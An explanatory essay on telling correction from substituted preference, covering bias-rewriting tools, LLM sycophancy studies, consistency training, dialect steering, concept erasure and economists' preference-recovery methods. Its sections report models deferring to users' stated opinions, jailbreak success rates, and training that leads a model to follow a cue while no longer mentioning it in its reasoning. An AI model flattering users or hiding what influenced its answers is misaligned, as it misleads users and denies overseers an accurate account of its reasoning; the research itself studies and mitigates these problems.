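Two edits show how hard it is to separate a writer's judgement from the information in a sentence. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *UnBias-Plus AI tool detects and rewrites bias in text* (2026) says the tool might change "noncompliant patient refused medication" to "patient declined medication". In the BiasBlocker project, ChatGPT changed "an illegal alien" to "a person" in a news report about someone charged with raping a 13-year-old girl.

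| Change | Judgement removed | Information that may be lost | Who might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| "noncompliant" deleted | The patient is difficult and ought to obey | The patient has repeatedly not followed the treatment plan | A doctor trying to work out why the treatment is failing |
| "refused" to "declined" | The patient was defiant | The patient said no firmly, perhaps after staff urged them to accept | A nurse who needs to record a formal refusal |
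| "illegal" deleted | The person, and not just an act, is unlawful | The accused was in the country without permission | A reader who thinks immigration status is relevant |
| "alien" to "person" | The accused is strange or does not belong | The accused is not a citizen | A lawyer, because US immigration law uses "alien" for a non-citizen |

In the medical note, "declined" keeps the main fact, that staff offered the medication and the patient did not take it. Deleting "noncompliant" is a clear improvement if this was the patient's first refusal, because the word added only blame. But if this was the tenth refusal, deleting the word could hide the pattern. The next doctor might see that the patient's blood pressure was still high and prescribe a stronger drug, not knowing that the patient had never taken the first one. The patient could object to both versions, because neither gives their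 reason for refusing.

A better note would be "Patient declined the tablets for the third time this month because they make her dizzy", which is less judgemental and more informative than the original. A filter can't write this because the original doesn't include how often she declined the tablets or why. A tool that prompted the nurse, who knows these details, to add them would probably do more good than one that supplied replacement wording.

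The news edit removes a fact about the accused (if it is a fact) along with the insult. A filter designed to remove only the insult could have written "a man living in the country without legal permission", if the report supported that. Some editors would still prefer "a person", perhaps arguing that immigration status is irrelevant to the charge and that mentioning it encourages readers to associate immigrants with rape. They would want the edit to remove this information. A reader who wants stricter border control might reply that the newspaper was hiding something the public should know.

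The two sides could agree on what every word means and still disagree about this edit, because they disagree about what a crime report should include. A developer whose filter always writes "a person" is siding with the editors, even if the developer thinks of the filter as correcting language.

### Job advertisements

The practical effect of an edit also depends on whether it changes what people do. Job advertisements are a common target for such edits. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) found that advertisements in male-dominated fields used more words associated with men, such as "competitive" and "dominant". In their experiments, women found a job less appealing when its advertisement contained more of these words. The wording seemed to affect women's sense that they would belong there more than their confidence that they could do the work.

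Castilla and Rho (2023) studied real online recruitment and found that gendered wording had little practical effect on who applied. The two results are compatible. A woman may like an advertisement slightly less and still apply because she needs a job, the pay is good and the office is nearby. Participants in an experiment have little besides the wording to base a rating on.

For an employer who wants more women to apply, the recruitment data are the better guide because they record applications rather than impressions. They suggest that replacing "competitive" with "motivated" will have little effect. The change could also mislead applicants if "competitive" describes the job accurately, as it would at a firm that ranks its sales staff every month and dismisses the lowest.

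### Cover letters

Rewriting can have a larger effect when every applicant does it. Before chatbots, writing a letter tailored to a particular job took time, so a good letter was some evidence that the applicant was able or interested. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer, a website where people bid for short contracts. Employers there had been willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, but they no longer were after AI writing tools arrived.

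Suppose, for example, that half of all applicants are suitable, and that 80% of suitable applicants write a tailored letter, compared with 30% of unsuitable ones. The probability that someone who sends a tailored letter is suitable is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If AI tailors everybody's letter, the probability is 50%, the same as before the employer read it.

Galdin and Silbert used a statistical model of the market to estimate what would happen if letters carried no information. In their simulation, employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These estimates depend on their assumptions about how employers choose.

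Another study of the same website, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), also finds that AI made cover letters less informative, but finds no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages changed. Both findings can be true. In the example, an employer who hires one person from each batch of applicants still makes the same number of hires, but is more likely to choose someone unsuitable.

Some applicants may gain from this. A capable programmer who writes in AAE, or in English as a second language, might once have lost a contract because of how their letter was written. If everyone's letters sound alike, employers can't penalise that applicant's English, but they also have no way to tell who studied the job carefully and wrote a thoughtful letter without help. Whether hiring becomes fairer depends on what employers use instead of the letter. Freelancer gives them other credible evidence of workers'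 quality, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* suggests that losing the letter as a signal could do more harm in markets without such evidence. Someone applying for a first job, for example, may have little besides the letter to show their ability.

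## Can a model be instructed or trained to disregard wording?

Developers can leave a text as written and try to change how the model responds to it by adding an instruction to the prompt, retraining the model, or altering its internal states while it runs. Instructions are the easiest option because anyone who can write a prompt can add one.

### Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested instructions against sycophancy. They took contested yes/no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a sentence giving the user's view, such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". Neither sentence contains an argument, so a model that disregarded the user's opinion would say yes equally often after both. The score compares the two rates:

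S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no) ]

If a model says yes to 60% of the questions after the first sentence and 30% after the second, the ratio is 2 and S is 0.30. A score of 0 means the opinion has no effect, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user. Most of the six models had positive scores, which usually rose with the user's certainty. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the most consistent effect, though a model might treat them as instructions.

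Instructing the models directly worked badly. Bhalla and Gligorić told them not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. This lowered some scores but raised Llama 4 Scout's, and it helped least when the user sounded most certain.

A longer prompt with ten worked examples did better. It had the model answer five short questions: what the user suggests, what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, which answer general knowledge supports, what the model would say if it ignored the user, and what its final answer is. For the wordings that expressed the most certainty, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means a model says yes 25 times as often when the user suggests yes, and 0.02 means about 5% more often.

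The same prompt made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with users, disagree more. Its average score fell from −0.06 to about −0.23. For the most certain wordings, it answered yes less than half as often when the user suggested yes as when the user suggested no.

Large values of S can be misleading because the score is based on a ratio. A rise in yeses from 5% to 15% gives a score of 0.48, while a rise from 85% to 95% gives 0.05. If a model never answers yes after one of the sentences, the score depends mostly on the one millionth that the researchers add to both rates to avoid dividing by zero. Opus's 1.40 is an average over several phrasings, so a single phrasing that produced no yeses could account for most of it.

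It's also unclear which part of the longer prompt helped. It included ten examples and had the model write five answers instead of one, and either change might have made the model steadier. A prompt with ten examples that never mentioned the opposite view would have been a useful comparison.

A model could also score 0 by answering yes to everything. Bhalla and Gligorić ruled this out because the models still gave both yes and no answers. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim and found that the evidence still changed its answers. They did not run this check on the other five models.

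### Ignoring users and ignoring evidence

That check matters because a model can become less sycophantic by becoming harder to persuade of anything. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual multiple-choice questions along with a claim supporting an answer the model had not chosen. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For half the questions the claim was wrong, and for the other half it was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

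| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the user's suggestion | 21% | 78% |
| Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion | 27% | 98% |

A test that measured only the first row would favour Opus 5. But Opus 5 followed the trustworthy source only 6 percentage points more often than it followed the user, compared with 20 points for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may sometimes be right to keep its own answer, especially if it has better information, but it also revised wrong answers less often than Sonnet 5 did.

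Shapira and colleagues compared each model with and without added instructions against sycophancy, which avoids the problem that models differ in knowledge. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they reduced both sycophancy towards the user and how often models accepted suggestions from trustworthy sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 across the four Claude and GPT models tested).

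A smaller response to the user does not prove that a model has been corrected, as an invented example shows. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right half the time, and a textbook is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the user's claim should not change the model's log-odds, while the textbook's should change them by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

| | Shift after the user's claim | Shift after the textbook's claim |
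|---|---|---|
| Ideal response | 0 | 2.2 |
| Original model | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Instruction halves every shift | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Instruction removes only the user's influence | 0 | 2.2 |

If the model is 80% confident in a wrong answer, the log-odds of the right answer are about −1.4. Without the instruction, the textbook raises them to 0.8, and the model switches to the right answer. The instruction halves every shift, so the textbook raises them only to −0.3 and the model stays wrong. A developer who measured only the first column would report that sycophancy had fallen by half.

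Sycophancy and the use of evidence may be hard to separate because models partly treat a user's opinion as evidence. In the same study, models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. They also followed the user's false claim about equally often whether the user would see the answer or only a private grader would, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to please the user. But the user had some special influence, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

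### Training a model to match its own answer

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same response whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the first, the model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options. The researchers then add a cue, such as the user saying they prefer the wrong option, and train the model to give its original response. Nobody has to write correct answers for the training, because it uses the model's own responses to the plain questions.

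The second version trains the model's internal states instead of its words. Let h(plain) and h(cue) be the states at the same word and layer in the two prompts. Training reduces the average of

‖h(cue) − h(plain)‖²

over all layers and over the words at the end that both prompts share.

The two versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted a user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after training on internal states. When the researchers instead copied the states from the plain prompt into the model, it resisted 86% of the time. The higher rate suggests that the training removed only part of the cue's influence. Copying requires a plain version of every prompt, which a deployed chatbot doesn't have.

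Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as part of a role-play. After training on its own responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of the disguised requests in one test, down from 67.8%. But here too, the model did worse on some legitimate requests. It answered 75.5% of harmless requests that only looked harmful, a smaller share than before training. The version trained on internal states answered 88.3% of them, but 38.1% of jailbreaks succeeded against it across two tests, compared with 5.7% for the version trained on responses.

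The method assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. If it answers the plain question wrongly, it will learn to give the same wrong answer whatever the user says. For the jailbreak training, the researchers therefore kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

Consistency training can also hide the influence it is meant to remove. It trains a model to respond to a question containing a cue with the explanation it gave for the same question without the cue. That explanation doesn't mention the cue, so the training discourages the model from mentioning it, even if the cue still affects the answer. A model that once wrote "the user suggests B, so I'll go with B" could learn to choose B and give some other reason.

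In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to resist one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They tested both models on that cue and five others. When a cue switched a model's answer, the model mentioned the cue much less often after standard consistency training than before. A person reading the models' reasoning to find out what had influenced them would therefore have missed a larger share of these cases.

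Their alternative rewards the model only for how often it follows the cue, and leaves it free to say anything in its explanation. The researchers sample many responses to the same question with and without the cue. If p is the share that choose the suggested answer with the cue and q is the share without it, each response to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

r = −(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 40% of responses choose that answer with the cue and 5% without it. Then p − q is 0.35. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Training therefore lowers p until it matches q, at which point the reward is zero for every response.

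On the cue used in training, this method reduced cue-following less than standard consistency training did. On the five other cues, it did equally well for Llama and better for GPT OSS. The models mostly still mentioned the cues that influenced them, although GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less often. The method needed only 64 questions, but each required 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it, or 16,384 responses in total.

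### One score for both dialects

In tests of sycophancy, the question without the user's opinion is a natural reference point. But there is no dialect-free version to compare with a sentence's African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) versions, so a developer who wants both to get the same score has to decide what that score should be.

Kondapally and colleagues used the score the model gave the SAE version as the target for both versions. If Llama 3.1 8B rated an SAE tweet 4 for intelligence and its AAE version 3, they trained it to give both a 4. They say they chose the SAE scores because they were less negative, and that they did not mean to make SAE the norm. Setting both scores to 3 or 3.5 would make the ratings equally invariant to dialect. The SAE score can also be the wrong target if the translation changed the tone. For instance, if the translator removed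 a swear word, the training would teach the model to ignore swearing as well as dialect.

The results were mixed, and the paper contradicts itself about which traits improved.

| Part of the paper | Traits on which bias fell |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication, articulation |
| Caption of the overview diagram | Unsophistication, stupidity, incoherence, determination, sophistication |
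| Results for tweets rated alone | Laziness, unsophistication, incoherence |

The results section also reports that bias grew for intelligence, articulation and sophistication, the opposite of what the introduction reports. The contradiction may come from confusion over signs. Cohen's d is positive when the SAE tweet scores higher, so bias against AAE usually gives a positive d for intelligence and a negative d for laziness. If d for laziness moves from −0.5 to −0.3, the change is positive but the bias has shrunk. The caption of the results chart treats every positive change as an increase in bias, which would be wrong for laziness if the chart shows signed changes in d. The paper does consistently report that improvements were less reliable when the model compared two tweets side by side.

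Refusals also complicate the comparison of scores before and after training. Before training, the model refused 42% of requests to rate single AAE tweets and 39% of those to rate single SAE tweets. Afterwards, it refused about 5% and 3%. Because the researchers left refusals out of their analysis, the two sets of scores may cover different tweets, which could account for part of any change in bias.

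The researchers also tried telling the model that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its evaluation. This reduced the bias for some traits, sometimes by more than the training did, but the results varied more between runs. In the essay-grading experiment, models told to ignore style still penalised informal language.

### Steering a model towards the user's dialect

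Activation steering changes a model's internal states while it runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies it to a different problem: models switching to SAE when they continue a text written in AAE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six open models tested preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

The researchers built the REAL-AAE collection from 17,479 tweets in AAE. A Gemini model translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE so that the researchers could check whether the meaning had changed. Three AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the translations, and all three agreed on whether the meaning had changed for 91% of them.

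To find a direction for steering, the researchers ran each model on thousands of matching openings in AAE and SAE. At each layer l, they subtracted the SAE state from the AAE state and averaged the differences over all the pairs. Dividing the average by its length gives a direction of length 1:

v̂ₗ = average of (hₗ(AAE) − hₗ(SAE)) / length of that average

If a state had only two numbers and the average difference were (3, 4), its length would be 5 and the direction would be (0.6, 0.8). When the model later reads or writes a text, the method adds a multiple of this direction to its state at every word:

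hₗ′ = hₗ + β wₗ v̂ₗ

Here β sets the overall strength, and the weights wₗ divide it among four layers. To choose the layers, the researchers damaged the model's representation of words that mark AAE, such as "finna", and then restored the original state at one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where restoring the state did most to bring back a preference for AAE endings.

They then gave each model the first part of a tweet and asked which of two endings, one in AAE and one in SAE, followed best. The table shows how often Phi-4, a Microsoft model, chose the ending that matched the opening.

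| Method | Matched an AAE opening | Matched an SAE opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 89.1% |
| Instruction | 41.5% | 90.1% |
| Four worked examples | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 45.1% | 88.7% |
| Steering | 58.3% | 88.7% |

Across the six models, steering raised the share of AAE matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while SAE matches stayed within 3 points of their original level. Comparing steering with the instruction is unfair, though, because the instruction was to treat the dialects as equivalent and judge only the meaning (invariance), while the test rewarded matching the user's dialect (accommodation). A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have no reason to prefer either ending. The worked examples and the fine-tuning did reward matching, so steering's advantage over them is better evidence for steering.

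The starting figures also depend heavily on details of the test. Without steering, Gemma-3 chose the AAE ending after 63% of AAE openings in one part of the study but 43% in the part that tested steering, where steering raised the figure to 61%. Phi-4's figure rose from 40% to 60% without steering when the researchers cut each tweet in the middle instead of at a point chosen by meaning. They think this is because a badly placed cut can leave words missing or repeated in the mismatched ending, so the model rejects it for reasons unrelated to dialect. Steered and unsteered models chose between the same endings, so these problems don't account for the improvement from steering, but they make it hard to say how strongly any model prefers SAE.

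In a more direct test, the same three AAE speakers compared continuations with and without steering for 200 openings, without knowing which was which. They thought the steered continuation matched the writer's dialect better in 73.0% of judgements and the unsteered one in 9.8%, and called the rest ties. They also found the steered text more natural (63.3% against 10.6%) and less often exaggerated (5.1% against 35.2%). However, the raters belonged to the team and knew its aims, and none came from the South. Ratings from AAE speakers outside the team would be stronger evidence.

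Too much steering creates the opposite problem, where people writing in SAE are offered endings in AAE. At the highest strength, Phi-4 matched an AAE opening 70% of the time, but its matches for SAE openings fell from 89% to 68%. A developer choosing β therefore has to decide how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

Matching the user's dialect makes the most sense when a model is continuing the user's own text. AAE speakers may prefer replies in SAE, as some did in the chatbot study that Mire and colleagues cite. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. Steering could allow that choice, because a developer can turn it on or off for each request.

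In the study, steered models more often gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral), with agreement rising from 74% to 86% for Phi-4. Agreement would also rise if steering made a model use one label more often. The study did not test whether steering changes how models judge AAE speakers. A model could continue a tweet in fluent AAE and still rate its writer as less suitable for a job.

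### Removing the information altogether

Instead of adding a direction to a model's states, concept erasure tries to remove one, so that the model can no longer use the information. If v̂ is a direction of length 1 that separates two groups, the simplest method subtracts the part of each state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Researchers first used this idea on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. In embeddings learned from ordinary text, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Removing the direction that runs from "he" to "she" makes "nurse" equally close to both. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this correction hides much of the bias without removing it. They took the 500 words most biased towards men and the 500 most biased towards women, applied the correction, and had a program sort the words into two groups by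 similarity. The groups still matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words stereotypically associated with women, such as "receptionist".

Later methods remove more of the unwanted information. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a classifier to detect it, removed the direction the classifier used, and repeated this until new classifiers failed. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that does this in one step for linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of the numbers in a state. They proved that after the erasure, no classifier of this kind can be trained to predict the information better than by ignoring the state.

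That guarantee does not cover a language model, whose layers can combine numbers in more complicated ways. Suppose the states for AAE texts are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for SAE texts are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear method has no average difference to remove. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every AAE text and −1 for every SAE text, which identifies the dialect. Imran and colleagues note that current tools cannot reliably remove such features from a model's internal states.

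Even a successful removal can take away something useful. Shapira and colleagues tried removing sycophancy from two open models by setting some of their parameters to zero. For each parameter w, they estimated how much its removal would increase the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers, and so make them less likely, using

change in ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The researchers protected the parameters that mattered most for ordinary questions and removed the 1,000 others with the highest estimates, out of billions.

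Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure from the user, while scores on general tests hardly changed. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from trustworthy sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only answers influenced by such sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same. By comparison, two searches for sycophancy with different examples shared 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and the use of evidence therefore overlapped substantially but far from completely, so a more selective method might separate them.

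Dialect poses a similar problem, because a model needs to recognise AAE to understand it. A model that could no longer tell AAE from SAE might judge the writer of "she been married" more fairly but misread the sentence as saying that the marriage is over, when in AAE it can mean that she has been married a long time and still is.

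## How can a correction be told apart from a substituted preference?

A developer can measure how far an instruction or a round of training changes a model's scores. Deciding whether the change is a correction is harder, because that depends on how much of the original difference was bias. Suppose raters give a formal letter 8 out of 10 on average, and an informal letter with the same content 6. The gap of 2 points is the sum of two numbers that nobody can observe separately:

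gap = v + b

Here v is the extra value the raters place on a formal letter, and b is the bias, the part of the gap that comes from an error in judging. If v is 2 and b is 0, a developer who closes the gap replaces the raters' preference with another. If v is 0 and b is 2, closing the gap corrects an error. It's also possible that v is −1 and b is 3, in which case the informal letter should score higher. More ratings would measure the gap more precisely, but any value of v would still fit, with b making up the difference.

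A correction based on ratings therefore needs an assumption about v or b. Arena's style control in effect treats the whole influence of length and formatting as b. Kondapally and colleagues had to choose a target score before they could train a model to rate both dialects alike.

### Why behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p is the procedure, including any biases, by which the person gets from those values to actions. Together they produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

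p(R) = π

At best, an observer knows a person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, they use a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Knowing π therefore can't rule out any account of what the person values.

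Take a rater who always picks a formal letter over an informal one. At least four descriptions fit.

| What she values | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Formal letters | Picks the letter she values more | Formal |
| Informal letters | Picks the letter she values less | Formal |
| Neither | Picks formal letters out of habit | Formal |
| Careful work, equal in both letters | Mistakes formality for care | Formal |

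A developer who wants to give someone what she values should write formal letters if she likes them, and informal ones if she likes those but chooses against her own preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which opposite goals lead to the same sensible move. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call; she calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them.

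Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate both the reward function and the planner. Since the two together produce the person's behaviour, that program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The silly explanations are hardly any longer than that. "She picks formal letters out of habit", for example, requires only the behaviour and an empty reward function. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. Reversing both the values and the planner in any explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so an explanation that gives a person the exact opposite values is about as simple as the original.

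The claim that realistic explanations are longer rests on informal arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is short, but only if they already knew that explanation.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Observation alone can't supply these. One plausible assumption is that people usually choose what they want when a choice is simple and they know the facts. This rules out the rater who likes informal letters but always picks formal ones. It doesn't distinguish a rater who likes formality from one who mistakes it for care, and disputes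 about corrections usually involve cases like that.

Evidence about how somebody decides can help tell the two apart. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the reader would have to know what the variables stood for, and researchers often don't know what a language model's internal states stand for.

### Choices that no wording reverses

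Economists meet the same problem when a change in presentation affects what people buy or how much they save. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on the choices that stay the same. Let C(X, d) be what a person chooses from a set of options X under condition d. The person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P\* y, if

y is not in C(X, d) for any X that contains both x and y, and any d.

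Bernheim and Rangel call the condition d an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that can affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to which option is better. The order of the options is an example.

Someone who picks the certain programme in the disease problem under both descriptions has unambiguously chosen it. If someone switches, the method doesn't rank the two programmes, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that ambiguity. They prove that the comparisons never run in a circle, such as a above b, b above c and c above a. The method also never overrules a choice that the analyst has accepted as relevant. For example, a shopper might take strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour but take nothing when there are thirty, so either strawberry jam or nothing could be best for that shopper.

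The analyst still has to decide which conditions are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. If a planner provides either a red car or a green one, the colour means the same to the driver whoever chose it, so colour is part of the option. The moment at which the person would have chosen is not part of the option, so it is an ancillary condition.

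By this test, the difference between "80% survive" and "20% die" is ancillary, because the patient gets the same treatment whichever description the doctor read. A letter's formality is part of the option when a rater is choosing a letter for a tenant to send, because the tenant would be sending a different letter. But if the rater only has to check whether the letter states the law correctly, its formality is ancillary.

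An analyst can also exclude choices that people made without understanding their options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step in front of cars. Nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, a rater who takes "she been married" to mean that the marriage is over has judged a meaning the writer didn't intend. A developer could ask raters what each sentence means and exclude ratings from those who got it wrong. This would remove misunderstanding without requiring the developer to say which dialect raters ought to like. But the method gives no grounds for excluding raters who understood the sentence and disliked it anyway.

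### People who choose consistently

Most framing experiments show each person only one wording, so researchers can't see who would have switched. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the numbers anyway. Suppose that researchers assign people to two wordings at random, and that 70% choose option A under wording 1 and 40% under wording 2. Suppose also that wording 1 only ever pushes people towards A. Then

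- the 40% who choose A under wording 2 would also choose it under wording 1, so 40% always choose A
- the 30% who choose B under wording 1 would also choose it under wording 2, so 30% always choose B
- the remaining 30% follow the wording.

Among the 70% who choose consistently, the share choosing A is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%. If q is the share of the followers who really prefer A, the share of the whole population that prefers A is 0.40 + 0.30q. This could be from 40%, if all the followers prefer B, to 70%, if they all prefer A.

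These results depend heavily on the assumption that the wording pushes only one way. Let d be the share of contrary people, who choose A only under wording 2. The share who always choose A is then 0.40 − d, and the share who always choose B is 0.30 − d. If d is 0.10, these shares are 30% and 20%, so 60% of consistent choosers favour A. If d is 0.30, all consistent choosers favour A, but they make up only 10% of the population. The other 90% could truly prefer either option, so the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

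A researcher could report any of the following as the "debiased" support for A. Each assumes that people were randomly assigned to the wordings and that the wording doesn't change what anyone really prefers.

| Support for A | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| 70% of everyone | Wording 1 reveals what people prefer |
| 40% of everyone | Wording 2 reveals what people prefer |
| 55% of everyone (the average) | Consistent choosers choose what they prefer, and everyone else is evenly split |
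| 57% of consistent choosers | They choose what they prefer, and the wording pushes only one way |
| 57% of everyone | The same, and the followers have the same mix of preferences as the consistent choosers |
| 40% to 70% of everyone | Consistent choosers choose what they prefer, and the wording pushes only one way |
| 10% to 100% of everyone | Consistent choosers choose what they prefer |

Averaging across wordings pulls results towards 50%, although the average looks like the most neutral figure. Goldin and Reck point out that this could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 49% of voters would say yes under either wording, 21% would say no under either, and 30% would follow the wording. Giving each wording to half the voters would produce 49% + 15% = 64% in favour, short of a two-thirds majority. Among consistent voters, support is 49/70, or 70%. Averaging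 an LLM judge's verdicts over several wordings similarly pulls the result towards the middle for texts on which the verdict changes with the wording.

Consistent choosers may also differ from everyone else. People with a lot at stake may resist the wording, and they may want different things from people with little at stake. In data on a pension plan, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between how much the default affected employees and whether they preferred to enrol. One remedy is to estimate preferences separately for groups of people with, for example, the same age and level of education, and then weight the results to match the whole population. This works if consistent and inconsistent choosers within each group want the same things.

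Another remedy is to vary how easily the wording sways people, perhaps by having half of them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. If the share who always choose A falls from 40% to 34% and the share who always choose B falls from 30% to 26%, the distraction has made an additional 10% of the population follow the wording. Six in ten of these people prefer A. This gives some evidence about the preferences of people who follow the wording only when distracted, but not of those who would follow it anyway.

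None of these methods can detect an error that people make under every wording. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who consistently choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later because they are impatient, though they would do better to wait. A rater who marks down African American English (AAE) whatever the instructions say would also be choosing consistently, so Goldin and Reck's method would count the penalty as a preference.

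### Is there a preference to recover?

The economists' methods assume that people have a preference and that the wording sometimes hides it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often form their preferences while answering the question. He quotes a joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

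His main evidence is an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where players considered two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet gave them an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave them a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. About half the players chose the safer bet, but 87% of those players then asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. The economists Grether and Plott designed an experiment to rule out 13 possible flaws in this research, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, and found that people still reversed their preferences.

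This matters to developers because they collect both choices between answers and scores for single answers. Slovic describes a problem about road safety in which 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people instead filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, their answers implied that only 4% would choose it. People seem to give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they fill in a matching value or rate options. Raters might therefore choose the more accurate of two answers but give the friendlier one a higher score. A reward model trained on their choices would then differ from one trained on their scores, and there would be no reason to treat either as the better measure of what the raters really want.

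Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to any attempt to recover preferences by removing errors. They discuss an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

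In their view, anyone who looks for the true value is imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. Their example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If nothing settles how to weigh health against enjoyment, he makes no mistake in reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

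Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that one can make sense of corrected preferences without an inner agent by using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this kind of view, corrected preferences are the ones a person would have if their attitudes were coherent, so they needn't already exist in anybody's head.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also thinks corrected preferences need no inner agent, but argues that coherence may not settle what those preferences are. Somebody might prefer a small flat near work one day and a large one near the woods the next. Even if rationality requires them to settle on one ranking, it may not determine which. Until they do, there may be no fact about which flat suits them better. Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel avoid the precision fallacy because their method can leave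 two options unranked.

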